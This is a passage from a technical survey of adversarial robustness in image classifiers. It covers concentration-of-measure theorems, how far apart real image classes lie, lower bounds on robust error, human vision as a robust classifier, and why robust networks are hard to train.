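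A deeper limitation is that the 73% is a share of all the arrays a classifier labels "cat", and nearly all of those look like static. All the photographs anyone will ever take are a vanishingly small fraction of 10^7,398 arrays, so all of them could be robust without contradicting the theorem. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar objection to concentration arguments in general. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its boundary, but natural pictures might all lie near the centre.

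Dai and Gifford argue that their theorem also applies to people. They imagine someone in a room who labels pictures on a screen, with a record to ensure that the same picture always gets the same label. The person leaves static unlabelled, so the labelled pictures make up less than half of all possible pixel arrays. The theorem then implies that a small change can turn most labelled pictures into unlabelled ones. To illustrate, they lay a faint line drawing of a parachute over static, which is a small change by some measures.

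The argument is valid, but most of the pictures that such a person would label are probably barely recognisable, like static with a hint of an outline, so a small change can make them unrecognisable. The theorem does not show that a small change can do this to a clear photograph.

### How concentrated are real pictures?

Researchers have also measured how vulnerable a classifier must be on real data because of concentration of measure. In a first attempt on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contained 1% of the digits and was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits in the dataset. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the data did not force its errors to be so close.

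In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a more general method. For ℓ∞ changes, they grouped the most densely packed training pictures into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as a hypothetical classifier's errors. They counted the test pictures within the perturbation budget of this error region. For ℓ2 changes, they built the error region from balls instead. The last column of the table gives the error rate under attack for Mądry and colleagues' network, which made about as many errors on unaltered pictures as the hypothetical classifier.

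| Test | Budget | Pictures in the error region | Pictures within the budget of it | Trained network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.49 | 5.14% | 5.83% | – |

On MNIST, the trained network was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points. The search may have missed better regions, in which case concentration accounts for even less.

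According to the third row, concentration would allow a classifier that mislabels 5.94% of CIFAR-10 pictures to have a robust accuracy of about 82%. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues mislabels a similar share, 6.32%, and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. This gap is much smaller than in 2019, but concentration still does not explain all of the remaining errors.

These estimates are somewhat uncertain because the data are limited. In the third row, the expanded region contained 18.13% of the test pictures but only 13.69% of the training pictures used to choose it. The method also shows only where a classifier's errors could lie. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that finding a classifier with those errors might be very hard or even infeasible.

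### Robustness requires localised data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They call such distributions "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues introduced the word "localised" for them to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

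The theorem applies to data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can make ℓ2 changes of up to ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

$$C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof starts from the inputs that are safe from attack, which must lie more than ε inside the region with the correct label. In high dimensions, trimming a thin layer from a region removes almost all of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.99 leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. If most of a class is safe, most of the class's probability must fit into the tiny volume that remains.

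Localisation is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, because several classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in regions that are far enough apart.

They give an example where the sphere version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a chosen point on a high-dimensional sphere, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that separates them at 0.1 is robust to much smaller changes. For example, an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can change the classification of only the outermost tenth of the first class and a negligible part of the second. The theorem's bound gives no information here because the first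 class is infinitely dense at the chosen point. The example does not contradict the theorem, which limits robustness only when the data are spread out.

### What happens at higher resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three image collections at several resolutions. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most independently. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image, so a larger λ means stronger localisation. The table shows the average λ over all classes.

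| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 15 kinds of vegetable seed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30, 30 kinds of food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB, the output of 10 image generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

If a pixel's range is 1, a λ of 0.80 corresponds to a box with sides typically 0.45 long, and a λ of 2.91 to a box with sides typically about 0.05 long. Pictures of the same things therefore become more localised as resolution increases.

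With these values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues has no practical use. At 32 by 32 pixels and λ = 0.80, the density U is at least about 10^1,067, but the bound at ε = 1 gives no information once U exceeds 145. The bound could be informative only for changes that typically move each value by half its range, while the attacks in the study typically needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01 per value.

The estimates of λ are rough. The calculation needs more pictures than there are values in each picture, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a few hundred or thousand originals. These copies may not cover everything the class contains, but a box around them probably includes a lot of empty space. The bound fails by such a wide margin that these errors are unlikely to matter.

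The attacks showed that sharper pictures were harder to classify robustly, although one might expect the opposite because localisation is necessary for robustness. The researchers trained 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, using four designs, each with ordinary training and three kinds of defence. At each resolution, they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this measure fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. The extra distortion needed to produce a particular wrong label also shrank.

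Attacks became easier only in that each value needed to change less. On Food-30, as the number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 480,000, the total Euclidean length of the change grew from about 2.0 to 5.2.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks, but a simple construction suggests that it comes from the networks and their training. A classifier for 400 by 400 pictures could average neighbouring pixels to shrink each picture to 64 by 64, then use the robust network for that size. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would be roughly as robust per value as the smaller network, although losing fine detail might reduce its clean accuracy. The best achievable robustness per value therefore need not fall much as resolution rises, even though robustness fell in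 the networks the researchers trained.

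## Do natural images and human vision show that a robust classifier exists?

The impossibility theorems do not rule out a robust classifier of photographs, and two arguments give reason to think that one exists. First, photographs with different labels seem to lie so far apart that no small change could make them identical. Second, people seem to recognise altered photographs without difficulty. Both arguments are fairly convincing at the usual perturbation budgets, but neither shows how to train such a classifier.

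### Why distance between classes is enough

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two pictures with different labels are at least 2r apart. They proved that for such data there is a classifier that labels every picture correctly, even after any change of size up to r. The proof works in any norm, as long as the same norm measures the separation and the change.

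Their classifier finds the distance from the input x to the nearest member of each class and returns the closest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \text{dist}\left(x, X^{(i)}\right)$$

Here X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all pictures in class i. Suppose x is a picture of a cat. Its distance from the set of cats is 0, and its distance from the set of trucks is at least 2r. An attack that moves x by at most r changes its distance from any set by at most r. The attacked picture is therefore at most r from the cats and at least r from the trucks, so "cat" is still the right answer (an attacker who uses the full r can at best force a tie).

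This condition is stricter than necessary, because a single pair of nearly identical pictures with different labels violates it. Pal and colleagues proved a version that allows exceptions. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class's pictures, and at most a fraction γ of the class's pictures lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ against ℓ2 changes of up to ε. It assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε, except where these enlarged regions overlap.

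One of their examples has two classes on very thin sheets that cross at right angles inside a cube with sides of length 2. The classes touch where the sheets cross, so they are not r-separated for any useful r. But only the points near the crossing are vulnerable. With ε = 0.01, a classifier can classify roughly 98% of the points correctly under attack, regardless of the cube's dimension.

### How far apart are real pictures?

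Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pictures with different labels in each of four image collections. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Collection | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Closest two training pictures | Closest test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
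| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a handful of training images that were very noisy or duplicates. In SVHN, for example, one image appears twice with different labels, so no classifier could get both copies right even without an attack.

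The budget for Restricted ImageNet is only about a third of the usual 4/255, but the classes would also be separated at 4/255. On MNIST they are still separated at the larger budget of 0.3, because twice that, 0.6, is less than the smallest distance between digits with different labels. At 0.4 they are no longer separated, so an attacker could turn two training digits with different labels into the same picture. Tramèr and colleagues could also change what people saw in most digits at this budget by altering them by hand.

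The distances are a little less impressive than they look. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, and two different photographs will rarely agree more closely than that at every pixel. The measurements show that the benchmark classes don't overlap at the usual perturbation sizes, but they show little about how similar the classes are in other respects.

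### The lowest possible error

When some pictures with different labels do lie close together, the next question is how many errors they force. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, answered it for two classes. If a cat and a horse are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and any classifier will be wrong about at least one. So the method pairs off as many cats and horses as possible, using each picture only once and allowing only pairs at most 2ε apart. With k pictures in each class and m pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least

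$$\frac{m}{2k}.$$

For instance, with 2,000 pictures per class and 200 pairs, the lowest possible error is 200/4,000, or 5%. Some classifier always reaches this limit. If every picture has a partner, no classifier can do better than guessing.

Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, where the goal is to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move is 0 if the distance is at most 2ε, and 1 otherwise. Pydi and Jog (2019) proved essentially the same formula in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*.

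Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error under ℓ∞ changes stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, it stays close to zero until the budget reaches 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn any image plain grey and no classifier could tell the two digits apart.

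With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of pictures an attacker can make identical is not enough to find the best possible accuracy. Suppose there are three equally likely pictures from three classes, and an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, it is right only a third of the time. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore list every group of pictures from different classes that an attacker could make identical. Within each group, the classifier's probabilities of being right about each picture under attack can add up to at most 1. A linear program then finds the probabilities that give the highest average accuracy.

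On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, there were about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the result from pairs alone.

For CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues report a lowest possible error of 0 at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. The error rises above 0 somewhere between 2 and 3, since at 3 an attacker can make many pictures from different classes identical. A budget of 2 covers every change that the standard ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets allow, so the positions of the pictures in this training set don't prevent 100% robust accuracy under either.

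Trained networks are far less robust than this. Dai and colleagues adversarially trained a network to distinguish planes, birds and ships. At a perturbation limit where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network misclassified nearly 60% of its training images under attack, compared with about 67% for guessing. Larger networks helped only at the smallest limit tested.

### What a sample of pictures cannot establish

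These results are about particular collections of images, but a robust classifier has to work on new ones. A sample can make the task look easier than it is. The classifier with the lowest robust error on the whole population has the same error, on average, on random samples, but another classifier may do better on any given sample. The lowest possible robust error on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than on the population, and it can be zero when the population's is not.

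Dai and colleagues' figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST show the effect. The full training set has roughly six times as many images of these digits as the smaller sample.

| ℓ2 budget | Lowest error, 1,000 digits per class | Lowest error, full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Among 4,000 images of cats and horses, the first conflicts appear at an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.2. In the full training set of 50,000 images and ten classes, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so the first conflict appears at half that distance, 0.106. Nobody knows how far that budget would fall with a billion images.

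Yang and colleagues concede that they cannot determine the underlying distribution. They argue that close pairs with different labels must be rare if they exist, because they found none between the test and training sets. This is reasonable, because none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures lies within 0.22 of a training picture with a different label, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of new pictures would. But the proof requires new pictures to be far from every possible picture of another class, and the 50,000 training pictures include only a tiny fraction of those.

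A more serious problem is that pictures can be well separated even when their labels are meaningless. If someone labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures at random, most would probably still be far from any picture with a different label. A classifier that memorised the labels could be accurate and robust on those pictures, but no classifier could predict the random labels of new ones. Separation in a sample therefore cannot establish that a robust classifier exists for the population without the further assumption that the true labels follow some stable rule. That assumption is plausible for cats and trucks mainly because people can apply such a rule.

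Separation also doesn't make the classifier easy to learn. The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible picture of a cat. Built from training pictures alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training picture. A new picture of a cat may be far from every truck in the training set but even further from every cat, so the nearest-neighbour classifier would mislabel it. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers are the same only with infinitely many samples or when the full extent of each class is known. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

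### People as a robust classifier

The argument from human vision avoids the sampling problem, because people can label images they have never seen. Pal and colleagues cite people as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy on natural images. They infer from this and their theorem that natural images must be localised.

People classify photographs robustly almost by definition, because the right answer is generally whatever people see. A person who still sees a cat after the picture is altered has classified it robustly. It is still an open question how often a small change can alter what people see.

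Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* that attacks designed for networks can also mislead people who have little time to look. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks fool people only under such time limits. This suggests that people classify images less robustly at a glance than after careful thought, so the "human classifier" in this argument should be someone with enough time to look again.

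Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle image changes made to fool networks also bias people's choices. But a bias is much weaker than an error. A change may make people choose one answer slightly more often across many trials without making anyone mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a truck.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which small ℓ2 changes to detailed ImageNet photographs misled people, and did so more easily when the attacked network had been made robust. Attacks on robust networks probably affect people more because these networks no longer respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use. Extra viewing time may not help people with these pictures.

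### When an attack spoils the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how often an attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget changes what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. They ran AutoAttack on their best network and asked people to label the altered pictures that had fooled it. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed one. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures, so human accuracy would level off near 90%.

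The network that holds the record on CIFAR-10 misclassified 26% of attacked pictures. If 10% of all attacked pictures were spoiled, and all of these were among its errors, then nearly two fifths of its apparent errors were not real ones. Its accuracy on the pictures that remained valid would be about 82% instead of 74%, which is still far from robust.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible under the current test, and note that the human limit of 90% matches the plateau predicted by their scaling law. The match may be partly a coincidence, given how far they extrapolate the law. The limit applies only to classifiers that agree with people, so it is not a mathematical ceiling on robust accuracy as benchmarks define it. As the separation results show, some classifier could give every attacked CIFAR-10 picture its original label and score 100%. But it would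 then label a picture a horse even after the attack had made people see something else, which is the excessive insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust MNIST networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues want to change the test so that attacks may produce only pictures that still fit their original label. This would make 100% accuracy a sensible target again, but someone would have to check each picture, because asking people is the only reliable method at present.

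### Has anyone really attacked human vision?

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a network, not people. An attack designed for people might make them misclassify many more images within the same budget, so 90% is an upper bound on human robust accuracy, just as AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy.

Nobody can properly carry out such an attack on human vision. PGD needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, which cannot be computed for a brain. Square Attack needs no gradients, but it may need thousands of answers about slightly different versions of one picture, and a person would tire or remember the original. Researchers therefore have to make pictures that fool networks and show them to people, relying on the attack to transfer. They expect published defences to withstand adaptive attacks, and human vision has not been tested to that standard.

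A network can do much worse on pictures that target it than on pictures that target other networks. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared four robust ImageNet networks with people on artificial pictures designed to make two of the networks disagree. Each network agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time when the pictures targeted other networks, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, when they targeted the network itself. People tested only on pictures that target networks may likewise look more reliable than they are. The paper cites Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that biological vision may also have adversarial weaknesses, which are specific to each individual and remain hidden because targeting one person is so hard.

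There is some indirect evidence that human vision is also vulnerable to small perturbations. Guo and colleagues (2022), whom Bartoldson and colleagues cite, found that individual neurons in the primate visual system are susceptible to adversarial attacks. But a change in one neuron's response does not necessarily change what the animal sees.

Human vision is strong evidence that the particular errors networks make are avoidable, because people usually classify the same altered images correctly. It is weaker evidence that a classifier can withstand every small change, because nobody has searched for the changes most likely to fool people.

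Dai and Gifford think the second conclusion is false because their theorem about all possible images applies to people too. Another version of the theorem measures a perturbation by the number of values changed. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, changing at most 57 of the 3,072 values can change the label of at least 73% of the images in any class that contains no more than half of all possible images. Like the ℓ2 version, this result doesn't show how well people do on clear photographs.

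Dai and Gifford also conclude, more plausibly, that a computer vision system that matches human vision should respond to some small changes, such as a faint line drawing laid over a picture, because people respond to them. The aim would then be a classifier that is sensitive to the same changes as people, rather than one that ignores every change below a certain size.

### Robust networks do not see as people do

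Adversarial training partly leads towards such a classifier. The November 2026 study describes earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020), who made pictures that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network. The newer study instead compared robust networks with each other.

The researchers took four networks with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% at the usual ImageNet budget. For each pair of networks they chose two labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently labelled "lion" and the other "race car". With eight classes and six pairs of networks, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, so ten people saw each one. They chose between the two labels and rated their confidence.

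| Predictor of one person's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A robust network that the picture targeted | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four networks did no better on the pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, matching that answer between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time.

The design guaranteed part of this result. The two networks always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them matched any given person's answer on each picture, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The informative finding is that no network did better than the others. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about as well as the other people did, and the other networks would have scored below 50%. The researchers confirmed this by simulating people whose answers followed one network's predictions. That network matched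 the simulated answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

The study also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks therefore also disagree with people, though much less than the networks that were attacked directly.

These results are not failures of robustness in the usual sense, as the researchers say, because the pictures were not slightly altered photographs. A network could be perfectly robust within 4/255 of every photograph and still draw decision boundaries outside that range that no person would, because adversarial training gives it no guidance there. The results therefore do not count against the existence of a robust classifier, or against people as an example of one.

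These results weaken the hope that making networks more robust will be enough to make them see as people do. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

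## If a robust classifier exists, why is it hard to find?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why attacks defeat every known classifier. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much training data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The first is unlikely at the usual perturbation budgets, because the classes are well separated and human vision is robust to such small changes. Other researchers have since proposed that networks are too small, that they rely on patterns people cannot see, or that they confidently assign far too many inputs to each class.

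### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model, the inputs of each class form a cloud around a centre, θ for label +1 and −θ for label −1. An input with label y is

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

where θ has d values of typical size 1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4). The learner does not know θ.

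Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every value of θ is 1 or −1. A learner can use the values of a single example of class +1 as the weights of a linear classifier. For new inputs of class +1, the score averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. The weights are mostly noise, but its effects largely cancel on ordinary inputs.

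The noise in the weights adds up under attack. The 10,000 weights have a typical size of about 4, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by about 10,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 20,000, and the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. If the classifier used θ as its weights, the attack would lower its score only from 10,000 to 5,000, and its answer would still be correct. A robust classifier therefore exists, but the learner has to average the noise out of the weights to find it. In this example, averaging ten labelled inputs is enough for a robust accuracy above 99%.

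Schmidt and colleagues found that, in general, one example is enough for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every value in even the best estimate of θ is so small that an attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The learner then can't infer the label from the altered inputs. The same perturbation works against every algorithm, so attacks also transfer between classifiers in this model.

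The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a slightly different model, where every value is exactly 1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding layer to an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

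Experiments on photographs also suggest that a shortage of data makes robust classifiers hard to find. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training pictures correctly under attack but only 47% of test pictures. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did.

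The model can't be used to calculate how many photographs would be enough. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and the 2024 record used 6,000 times as many pictures as the original training set without closing the gap. But the extra pictures came from a generator, so this is not a clean test of the theory. If the generator learned only from the original 50,000 photographs, its pictures cannot replace millions of independent ones.

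Bubeck and colleagues argue that a lack of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists among a known set of candidates, a learner can find it with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each bad candidate fails on some examples, so a moderate sample rules out nearly all of them. But the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters that describe the candidates, so a family with millions of parameters might need more photographs than CIFAR-10 contains. The theorem also allows the learner to check every candidate, which could take exponential time.

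### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem is about that search. They constructed a classification task with three properties:

- a simple linear classifier is accurate, and an algorithm can find it quickly;
- a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that withstands large perturbations;
- no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find a classifier that withstands even small ones.

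A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual examples. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the loss is an average over the training examples. For the constructed task, such an algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the errors are exponentially small.

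The construction makes the classes differ robustly, but in a way that averages don't show. Suppose that along one secret direction, inputs of class A take the values −1 and 1 equally often. Inputs of class B take the value 0 two thirds of the time, and −√3 or √3 one sixth of the time each. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, yet every class A value is at least 0.73 from every class B value. Anyone who knew the direction could classify robustly, but an algorithm that compares means and variances would find no difference between the classes. Bubeck and colleagues used several secret directions and distributions that match a Gaussian in many more such statistics.

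A task like this can still be easy without an attacker. If one extra input value is 0.01 for class A and −0.01 for class B, a classifier can read the label from that value, but an attacker can flip its sign with a tiny change.

The theorem covers tasks built to be hard. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs robustly is hard in the same way, and nothing suggests that an algorithm using only averages over the training data couldn't learn the shape of a cat. The theorem also leaves out algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for those too, but could not prove it. People learn to recognise objects fairly robustly, which is some evidence against computational hardness for photographs, although much of the search for a robust classifier may have happened during evolution.

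### Networks that are too small

Mądry and colleagues had found that robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that may explain why. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training points in d dimensions, and its squared error is lower than the noise variance σ² by an amount g. Then, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L is at least

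$$\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are enough to fit n data points, but the Lipschitz constant L of the fitted function is then at least of order √d, where d is the input dimension, so small changes to the input can have large effects. A smooth fit, with an L that does not grow with d, takes about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen independently of the data. By concentration of measure, its output is almost the same for nearly all inputs, so the chance that it matches all n randomly noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This bound is close to the best possible, because a function that stores every training point and places a smooth bump around each needs only about nd parameters.

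Bubeck and Sellke estimated what this means for ImageNet, though they call the estimate highly speculative. ImageNet has 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each, and they guessed that its effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than 200,000. A robust network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The billion-parameter network of Wang and colleagues is still well short of that range. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40, in which case a robust network would need about 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than Wang and colleagues' network has.

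For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, nd is about 154 million. The 2024 record network has more than twice that many parameters and is still not robust. But it trained on 300 million generated images, for which nd is nearly a trillion.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The inputs must be concentrated, or a mixture of concentrated groups, and it is unclear how well photographs fit this description. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that for general data, a parameter count proportional to n may be enough. The labels must also contain noise, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a network can avoid the problem if training stops before the network fits the noise, and early stopping helps adversarial training in practice.

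Nor does a smooth fit to training pictures guarantee robustness on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a fantastic open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked out part of it. If a network has squared training error e and an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ρ, its error under attack is higher on new data than on training data by at least

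$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{e} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.04, e = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the error under attack is at least 0.0175 higher on new pictures than on training pictures. No network can predict the noise in new labels, but a smooth network that has memorised the noise in its training labels keeps a low error on them even under attack. A larger network may therefore fit its training pictures robustly without being robust on new ones.

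### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. They called these patterns non-robust features. A feature here is any number computed from the picture. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation.

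To test this, they made a training set in which every label looks wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a target class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class's label. A picture labeled "dog", for instance, might still look like a cat. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

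| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every altered cat is labelled "dog", a network that learned the visible pattern would call every real cat a dog. The network in the last row still labelled 43.7% of test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for real dogs.

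In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until a robust network represented it internally in almost the same way as the training picture. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they made the pictures using an ordinary network instead of a robust one, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. So some of the vulnerability comes from the data, not only from the training method.

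The theory could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures with fixed targets. Transferred attacks most often fooled the kinds that learned the most from these pictures.

These experiments show that useful non-robust features exist, but not that they account for every adversarial example. When the targets are random, some information from robust features leaks into the altered pictures, although Ilyas and colleagues cite work that found the effect to be small. They also cite adversarial examples that contain no useful features, and a new network trained on these learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of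 parameters.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for a cause inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Three features in two dimensions, for example, might point 120 degrees apart. Increasing one by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. An attacker can combine many of these side effects in ways that natural images never do.

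In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from these angles. PGD found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers. They think overlapping features are enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without them.

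### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If non-robust features carry information that robust ones lack, a classifier that uses only the robust ones must lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), and Tramèr and Boneh later adapted that distribution for their theorem about two kinds of perturbation. In the original distribution too, one strong value matches the label 95% of the time, and a small ℓ∞ change can make the many weak values indicate the wrong label.

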